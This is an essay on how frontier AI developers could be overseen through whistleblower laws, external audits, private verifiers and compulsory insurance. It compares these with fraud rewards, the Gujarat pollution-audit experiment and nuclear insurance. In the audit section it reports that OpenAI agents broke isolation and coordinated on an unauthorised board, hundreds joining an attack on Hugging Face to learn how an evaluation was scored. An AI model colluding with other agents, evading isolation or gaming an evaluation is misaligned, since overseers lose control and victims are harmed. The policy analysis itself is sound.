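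Rewards may do more good by deterring fraud than by exposing it. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. The programme began for every listed company at once, which left no obvious comparison group. But some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, including its pension funds, so companies whose shares those funds owned already faced a similar risk. The accounting researchers Berger and Lee compared these companies with the rest. After the SEC programme began, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22% at companies that had not faced this risk before, relative to those that had. The estimate relies on a score based on signs of manipulation in a company's accounts, and the score could also fall if companies became better at hiding fraud.

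*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examined four groups of successful Medicare whistleblower lawsuits. It compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on similar care that the lawsuits did not affect. The lawsuits recovered $1.9 billion and prevented an estimated $18.9 billion of spending over five years. Federal agencies spent less than $108.5 million on all such lawsuits in 2018.

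Most of the savings came from one group of lawsuits, over the "outlier" payments that hospitals receive for unusually expensive patients. A passage from the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) attributes $17.46 billion to this group. The other three groups prevented about $1.4 billion of spending and recovered nearly $1 billion. That is still a good return for the government, but these were among the largest successful cases, so a typical lawsuit probably prevents much less.

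### Paying AI whistleblowers

A reward scheme for AI would need another source of money, because a warning that prevents a catastrophe recovers no money. The government could pay whistleblowers a share of fines, but SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10 to 30% would be at most $300,000. The penalty for a single violation would also fall short of the SEC's threshold for paying a reward. But a reward of 10% of the largest fine the EU could impose on a company with Anthropic's revenue would be about $200 million, which might tempt people to exaggerate.

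Some AI staff may already qualify for rewards under older laws. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, an employee could presumably seek an SEC reward for exposing a false statement to investors, including one about safety. A developer that lied about safety to sell a model to the government might face a False Claims Act lawsuit. But neither law rewards an employee for exposing a dangerous release if the company has told investors and customers the truth.

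### What happened to AI employees who objected

AI researchers can have much more to lose than the whistleblowers in these studies. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that people who refused to sign would lose all their shares, and that those who signed could not tell anyone about the agreement. An expected reward of $140,000 would outweigh the risk of losing $2 million only if the chance of that loss was below 7%.

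In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

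In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from these two accounts who is right, since companies sometimes invent an unrelated reason to dismiss a critic and sometimes really have one. Because the evidence will often be unclear, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof.

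### What SB 53 protects

Under the employee section of California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces, a dismissed employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues, and if the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

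SB 53 might not have helped the executive OpenAI dismissed. It protects reports of catastrophic risks and of violations of the law itself, and concerns about child safety usually involve neither. California's general whistleblower law would have protected her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking some other law.

When a catastrophic risk breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it. According to FindLaw, these are employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

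| What the person reports | Safety staff | Other employees | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of SB 53 or another law | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A smaller danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Developers cannot enforce a contract that prevents such a report. But the law does not mention shares, so a court may have to decide whether it forbids a company from taking back an employee's shares. The law also does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, although press coverage made OpenAI back down in Kokotajlo's case.

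Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send whistleblowers monthly updates on the investigation and show reports and responses every quarter to officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Anonymity may be as hard to protect here as it would be for speak-up guardians at an AI company, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that nothing in the law explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the whistleblower.

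### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected every employee, as well as contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed these protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which were worried about their trade secrets.

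All employees can still report a breach of the law, according to LawAI, so critics are only partly right that the amendments left out most of the people who work on AI. An engineer outside the safety team could, for example, report that the company had misled the public about its tests. Contrary to a Public Press report, the law also protects some warnings before harm occurs, namely those from safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger".

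The exclusion of contractors is more serious. Developers often hire outside specialists to look for dangerous abilities in their models, and they may be the first to find one. Some employees will also struggle to know whether the law covers them. A broad reading of "responsible for" safety incidents includes anyone who works on information security, but a court might limit it to a small safety team. The company decides who has these responsibilities, so reorganising its safety teams, as OpenAI did in July 2026, could also change who is protected.

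SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so a safety researcher who had predicted it exactly would not have met the threshold unless they also had reason to expect something far worse.

The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee could cost a company more. LawAI thinks employees can recover damages under California's existing labour law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts litigation over what employees can claim.

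### Federal and European law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal law that protects private employees who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger doesn't involve breaking a law. The danger wouldn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also void agreements that force employees into private arbitration, which companies use to keep disputes out of public view.

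In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and none of these protections seems to have become law.

Congress might also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by two House members that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on the draft's wording, this could include SB 53's employee protections. New York relies partly on its general employment law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger in any industry. That law might be safer from a federal override aimed at AI.

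The EU adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019. Dey and colleagues note that it encourages people to report to their employer first and does not require member states to offer rewards. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco area because couples there often both work in AI. The AI Act is due to extend the directive to people who report breaches of the Act from August 2026. The Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can sometimes report a neglected danger as a breach. These protections will probably help few of the people who build frontier models, because most leading developers are American.

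### When the feared conduct is legal

An agency that receives good evidence of fraud can prosecute, because fraud is illegal. But if a safety researcher reports that a new model is too dangerous to release, the agency may agree and still be unable to stop the release. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. In that case, the researcher has taken a risk and achieved very little, even if the law protects them well.

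SB 53 partly solves this by turning a developer's own safety framework into a legal duty. An employee who sees the company skip a promised test can report a breach, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But this covers only the commitments in the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their stronger commitments out of the frameworks that SB 53 enforces, which reduces the number of breaches their staff could report.

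Warnings about legal conduct are also harder to judge, because they may rest on a forecast that equally qualified colleagues dispute. A law that requires a reasonable belief, as both SB 53 and Grassley's bill do, protects an honest researcher who turns out to be wrong. Officials still have to choose which warnings to investigate, because they wouldn't have enough staff to look into every disagreement among researchers, and researchers would conclude that reporting is pointless if none were investigated.

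### Secrets that a whistleblower might reveal

Companies have good reasons to keep some reports out of the press. Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon may be dangerous to publish, and a report on weak security could help someone steal the model. Rivals could also learn valuable details about how a company trains its systems. But a company can cite the same reasons to hide a danger from the government.

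In California, whistleblower reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year. LawAI criticises the lack of confidentiality requirements for external reports, but the committee's analysis describes a requirement that the attorney general keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. A whistleblower may need protection for much longer, since some False Claims Act cases take five or ten years.

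Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials act. If the attorney general receives a credible warning and does nothing, campaigners will see at most a number in an annual summary. The state could let an employee take a report to a second body with the necessary security clearance, such as a legislative committee, if the attorney general has not responded by a fixed date. The employee could then try that body before going to the press, and officials would have a reason to respond in time.

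## Outside auditors

A whistleblower usually sees only one part of a company and risks their career by reporting on it. An outside auditor can ask to see the rest, and finding problems is the auditor's job. But the company normally chooses and pays its auditor, just as American hospitals choose and pay the accreditors that have missed many serious deficiencies. An audit's value therefore depends on what the auditor can see and who can end the contract.

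### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit with two parts. The auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compares the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Both parts need secure access to information the developer does not publish.

The audit would cover four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, for example in a cyberattack; a model behaving in ways nobody intended; theft of a model or of users' data; and social harms such as addiction to AI. This list is much broader than those in most safety frameworks, which concentrate on a few catastrophic dangers.

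Auditors would look at the whole company, not just individual models. A model that does well in a test may still be dangerous if thieves can copy it or managers ignore the results. Auditors would also check how the company uses models internally, since an auditor who tested only OpenAI's products would have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Auditors would need to see how a model works inside, how the company trained it, how managers reached their decisions and how they divided computing power. Outsiders could not check, for example, whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised, but auditors with the allocation records could have. Auditors would also interview staff, because records can be false, as they were at the Texas City refinery.

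Companies will worry about their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some auditors read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which would be a problem if the company's own model wrote it.

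An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and expire when any of them stops being true. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as management, at regular intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically.

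### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, take less on trust and look at more of the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
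| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted, across more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors watch every test in which a model might reach the internet. At AAL-1, an auditor might watch the monitors work and accept the developer's list of tests. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare that list with computing records and question the engineers. The auditor could rule out hidden tests or altered records only at AAL-4.

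Today's audits can therefore catch carelessness and honest mistakes much better than deliberate concealment. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes auditing, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have some stake in the idea. But they admit that the most reliable audits are not yet possible, and they would have little reason to say so if they only wanted to sell audits.

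### Why client-paid auditors report what clients want

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $500,000 in profit from a client over the next few years and will lose the client by reporting a serious failure. If a false report has a 2% chance of being discovered, honesty is more profitable only if the penalty for a false report exceeds $25 million. If someone repeats one audit in five and catches every false report among them, that threshold falls to $2.5 million. If the client cannot drop the auditor, a very small penalty is enough.

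These figures are invented, and many auditors would report honestly whatever the consequences for them. But companies can move their business from strict auditors to lenient ones, so the lenient ones may end up doing most of the audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. The auditor measures the factory's air and water pollution and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can punish the owner. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

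Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system at 473 factories over two years. About half of them, picked at random, kept the old system. At the others, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
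- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but 59% actually did. Auditors often gave a reading just below the limit, which suggests that many had decided on the result in advance.

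Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a normal distribution, this would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The average improvement was modest, but the dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to fear the board, made the largest cuts.

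### Which reform made the difference

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements. The bonus for accuracy started a year later. Comparing the two years gives some idea of its effect, but by the second year auditors had also had a year to learn that the repeat measurements were actually being done.

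Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the result. In the calculation above, random assignment and the central fund remove the fear of losing a client, repeat measurements make a false report easier to catch, and the bonus means that a false report costs the auditor more money. A government that copied only one of these changes could not be sure it had picked the right one.

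The central fund would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because few are qualified, each new one needs time to learn how the company works, and every change of auditor exposes the company's secrets to more people. An agency could instead assign an auditor for a fixed term of several years, which would still stop the company from dismissing the auditor for reporting bad news.

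Repeat measurements would work for some questions and not others. Two honest teams can disagree about whether a model helps with a cyberattack, because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. A regulator that punished every disagreement might punish the more skilful team. But a second team can easily check whether a monitor was running, or whether a company has disclosed every loss of control that appears in its records.

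### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The non-profit METR has shown how much an outside organisation can find out when it has access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it examined the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

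METR also concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. Nobody could have worked this out from public documents. Better security around the answer key would not remove this motive, so a company that misunderstood it could fix the wrong problem.

But METR arrived after the attack, no law required OpenAI to give it access, and it had to rely largely on OpenAI's records. METR has traditionally been funded by donations, so it has less reason to please developers than a firm that depends on their fees. It still needs their permission for future access, which gives it some reason to avoid offending them.

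### Voluntary testing by the government

The US government also tests models before release, with the developers' agreement. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The following month, President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, as reported in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

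The White House decided to show the details of its AI model evaluation framework only to a select group of companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A coalition of AI policy groups objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The government may have good reasons to keep particular tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But if it also hides the general rules, outsiders can't tell how much a government review is worth.

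Government testers do not depend on developers for fees, but they are open to political influence. Officials asked staff at the testing center to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and it may not welcome a test result that delays one of them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence.

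### The White House deadline for hiring auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They set this date at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) on 3 December, and the White House published it in a statement on X, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

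The SI Force is a group of senior officials assigned to coordinate federal policy on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

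The Super Intelligence Force has a thin legal basis. Trump announced it on social media on 4 October without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The executive order that preceded it concerned terminology, and told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). A president can ask his officials to work together without a new law, but this gives them no authority over a private company. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the government announced no way to enforce its accord with the developers.

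The accord's wording lets each company choose its auditor. Each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its safety controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company presumably pays the auditor, since it does the hiring.

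| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's reformed system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | Presumably the developer |
| Who repeats the auditor's work? | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers | Nobody, as far as the companies have announced |
| Who receives the report? | The pollution board | The pollution board | A committee of the developer's board |

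The accord thus resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. In one way it is weaker, because even the unreliable reports in Gujarat went to an agency that could punish the factory. An independent board committee could still make good use of an honest report, but it could also keep a worrying one to itself. The companies have not announced any requirement to publish the results or send them to the government.

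Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but she is right about the gap.

The timetable adds to the difficulty. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. Each company will also "aim to" have its board committee review compliance by that day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit, so the committees may hold their first reviews without a finished audit. An auditor hired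 in December could help write the January standards, but would then be judging its own work, a conflict that Desai warns about.

The SI Force has limited time to follow up. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February, less than two weeks after the board reviews are due. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report covering the control of models and accountability for them, which could recommend stronger audits.

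Opinions of the accord depend partly on what people expect to replace it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a positive step towards self-regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* accepts that the safeguards are sensible but expects them to slow nobody down as long as companies gain more from racing ahead than from avoiding safety failures. The dates at least give the public something to check, since journalists can ask each company on 1 January whom it has hired and on what terms.

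### Putting audits into law

The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Congress could use a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, whose office has published a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's definition of AI includes any set of techniques, such as machine learning, meant to approximate a cognitive task. An audit requirement for frontier developers would need a much narrower definition, or it would cover thousands of companies whose software poses no serious danger.

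A discussion draft has no legal force, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress remains at an impasse. American developers will therefore probably begin their first audits under the accord alone.

If Congress does write an audit clause, the experience in Gujarat suggests that requiring an "independent" auditor would not be enough, because the developer could still choose and pay the auditor. A stronger clause would have an agency assign the auditor, pay it from a levy on the industry, send a second team to repeat some of the work, and receive the full report. The clause would also have to say what the agency can do about a bad report, since Gujarat's factories cleaned up under a board that could punish them.

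### Private verifiers competing for clients

Some researchers want private companies to do more than audit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them, and the government could withdraw the licence of one that failed. These regulators could pay higher salaries than a public agency and change their methods faster.

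Dean Ball, who later contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, would make such a system voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes protecting developers certified by a licensed private body from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The protection would not cover developers that acted recklessly or deceitfully. The government would regularly review the private bodies and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored violations.

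The worry is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. This has happened with vehicle inspections. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million inspections at 11,423 private facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles, and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. This leniency was illegal, but the threat of punishment did not stop it.

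An emissions-testing garage loses very little when one driver goes elsewhere. If three verifiers shared the accord's six signatories equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Ball's plan could increase the temptation to be lenient, because a certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits is worth far more than a pass on an emissions test.

Hadfield, Clark and Ball all rely on the government to withdraw a bad verifier's licence. This could work for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes. Officials would have to judge a frontier AI verifier by repeating some of its tests, which requires the expertise that the private market was supposed to provide. They might also hesitate to close one of only three verifiers, since its clients would lose their certificates through no fault of their own.

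But verifiers could still compete if developers didn't choose them. An agency could license several verifiers, assign them to developers and give more work to those whose findings a second team confirms. Verifiers would then gain business by being accurate. The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes might even persuade developers to accept a verifier they had not chosen.

### Who could do the work

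The companies had four weeks between their December meeting and the deadline for hiring auditors, and there are few good candidates. Like public agencies, auditors must compete with developers for specialists. Small non-profits such as METR have the technical skill but could not audit six large companies at once. Large accounting firms have plenty of staff and long experience of checking management controls, but many also have business ties to developers. PwC, for instance, became a reseller of OpenAI's business product in 2024.

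Desai points out that specialists in testing models and in auditing organisations each lack skills the other has. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work together. For example, an accounting firm might examine how managers approve a release and hire a specialist to test the model. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has begun something similar with a company called AIUC, combining a standard security audit with tests of AI agents that auditors repeat every quarter. Developers release major models almost as often, so auditors testing quarterly would examine most models only once before the next appeared.

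Rules that make auditors more independent also worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. This would exclude many of the people best qualified to start now, and Paul Christiano's withdrawal from government work on OpenAI shows how much expertise can be lost to one conflict of interest. A government could pay for training, but new auditors would still need experience inside a developer or similar experience elsewhere.

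Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a body to inspect auditors, to keep standards up as the profession grows. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. Audits can still be poor under such a body. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate for all audits was probably lower, because the inspectors often chose risky ones.

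People who inspect auditors can also go to work for the firms they inspect. KPMG hired a former employee of the US board that inspects auditors, who brought confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The firm used leaked information to improve its work on those audits before inspectors arrived, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A body inspecting AI auditors would recruit from a much smaller group of experts, many of whom could expect their next job to be at a firm they inspect.

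## Liability and insurers

Insurers have a strong reason to find out how careful a company is, because they have to pay for the damage if they miss a danger, whereas an auditor may lose a client. This works only if the law makes the company pay for the harm it causes, because otherwise the insurer would have no claims to pay.

### From a right to sue to an insurer's questions

Suppose a developer's agents have a 5% chance each year of breaking into a hospital's computers and causing $20 million of damage. If the hospital can sue and is sure to win, the developer would pay an average of $1 million a year. It may prefer to pay an insurer slightly more than that to take over the risk. The insurer then profits from every year without a break-in, so it may ask how the developer confines its agents, charge less if monitors cover every test, or refuse to insure a careless company.

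But insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer pays for the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. Halving the chance of a break-in would save the uninsured developer $500,000 a year, but would save it nothing if it were insured at a fixed premium. Lowering the premium by $500,000 would restore the incentive, but the insurer must first be able to tell that the risk has fallen, and it will probably depend on auditors for that.

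### Losses too large for anyone to pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court might order. For example, a developer might have $100 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. Its insurer would cover the first $10 billion.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected loss per year | Value of halving the risk |
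|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| The developer | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| The insurer | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

A safeguard that halves the risk for $150 million a year is well worth having. But the developer would lose $100 million a year by paying for it, and the insurer would gain only $5 million a year by insisting on it. Larger damages would not help, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has.

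Some developers could pay more than this example assumes. But Anthropic, for instance, has promised to spend far more than the cash it holds, and its shares would probably lose most of their value after a catastrophe.

If the law required $500 billion of cover and someone sold it, the premium would be at least $500 million a year. By halving the risk, the safeguard could then save the developer $250 million a year, so the developer would buy it. Compulsory insurance can therefore correct the judgment-proof problem in principle, but only up to the amount that insurers can pay.

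### Trout's test for when insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) starts with the reasons a company might take too little care even when victims can sue. It may be unable to pay full damages, expect a government bailout, or be racing its rivals. Its founders may be overconfident. It may also neglect safety research because competitors would benefit without paying for it. Insurance can help most where these problems are serious. If a company is already careful enough, insurance is more likely to add moral hazard than to make it safer.

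Trout then asks whether the insurer will do enough to outweigh the moral hazard. The insurer can leave the company to pay part of each loss, base the premium on the company's risk, monitor its conduct, or refuse claims when the company breaks the policy's conditions. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. How much of this the insurer does depends on the kind of client, risk and insurer, and on the competition between insurers.

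On this test, insurance adds little when products are faulty, because customers already punish the seller. It could add more for catastrophes that harm third parties, where the chemical industry's voluntary code achieved least. Trout finds many of the necessary conditions in frontier AI, including a shared reputation that one company's accident could ruin, but he does not expect a suitable insurance market to develop without a law.

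Trout proposes compulsory insurance limited to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, ideally as a mutual owned by those developers. Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout thinks the scheme would work best if the law made developers liable without proof of fault, or made one party alone responsible for each accident. He thinks a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits would be worse.

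The ban on captives makes sense because a captive's money comes from the company it insures, so no outsider has a reason to check the risk. In a mutual, rivals would have a reason to check it. If six developers each promised up to $10 billion after a catastrophe at any of them, the other five would together owe up to $50 billion for one at the developer described above. Halving its risk would be worth $25 million a year to them, five times as much as to the commercial insurer. The $150 million safeguard would still look too expensive. The members might also agree on rules that suit them all because they cost little to follow.

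Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could benefit if such insurance became compulsory. He discloses this and says the company did not fund the research. His proposal of a single insurer would also exclude most insurers from the market for catastrophic risk, so it does not favor the industry in general.

### The case against relying on insurers

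The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually make good regulators. Trout cites their *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard or underpriced risks to win market share. Some even encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An insurer pays when a victim wins in court, whether or not the client was careless, so it can be rational for the insurer to have clients hide information, for example by not writing down warnings that could help a victim win.

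Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff made a similar case about cyber insurance in 2025. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms. If a client can pay criminals $1 million or spend $5 million rebuilding its systems, its insurer will prefer the ransom, even though the money may fund an attack on someone else.

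CSIS accepts this account but blames missing infrastructure. Cyber insurers could not see inside their clients' systems, did not pool data on attacks and had no common standards for auditors to check clients against. CSIS proposes creating all three for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard data on AI incidents rather than wait for insurers to collect it.

Cyber insurance is a worrying precedent because insurers had thousands of clients and many claims to learn from, but still did little to improve security. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have about six clients and might have no claims to learn from. The single insurer Trout proposes would remove the price competition that Schwarcz and Wolff criticise, but it would still struggle to tell whether a developer's risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

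### Anaesthesia and nuclear power

Insurers did better in anaesthesia. In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists accounted for a disproportionate share of what malpractice insurers paid to injured patients. Their professional society studied insurers' files on closed claims and found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they were not getting oxygen. Devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath could have prevented many of these injuries. Harvard's teaching hospitals, which jointly owned their insurer, adopted monitoring standards in 1985, and the society adopted national ones a year later. Some insurers charged lower premiums to doctors who used the devices.

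Deaths and premiums both fell over the following years. Insurers deserve only part of the credit, because better drugs and training also contributed and doctors led much of the effort. The insurers' most useful contribution was probably their files, in which the same few mistakes recurred. AI insurers have no such files on catastrophes, but records of agents escaping from tests could serve a similar purpose.

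Nuclear power is a closer precedent for insuring against a rare disaster. CSIS recounts that private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each operator buys a policy from a pool of insurers, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the operators of all American reactors share the excess. The policy and the shared payments together provide about $16 billion, and the operators' liability is capped at roughly that amount.

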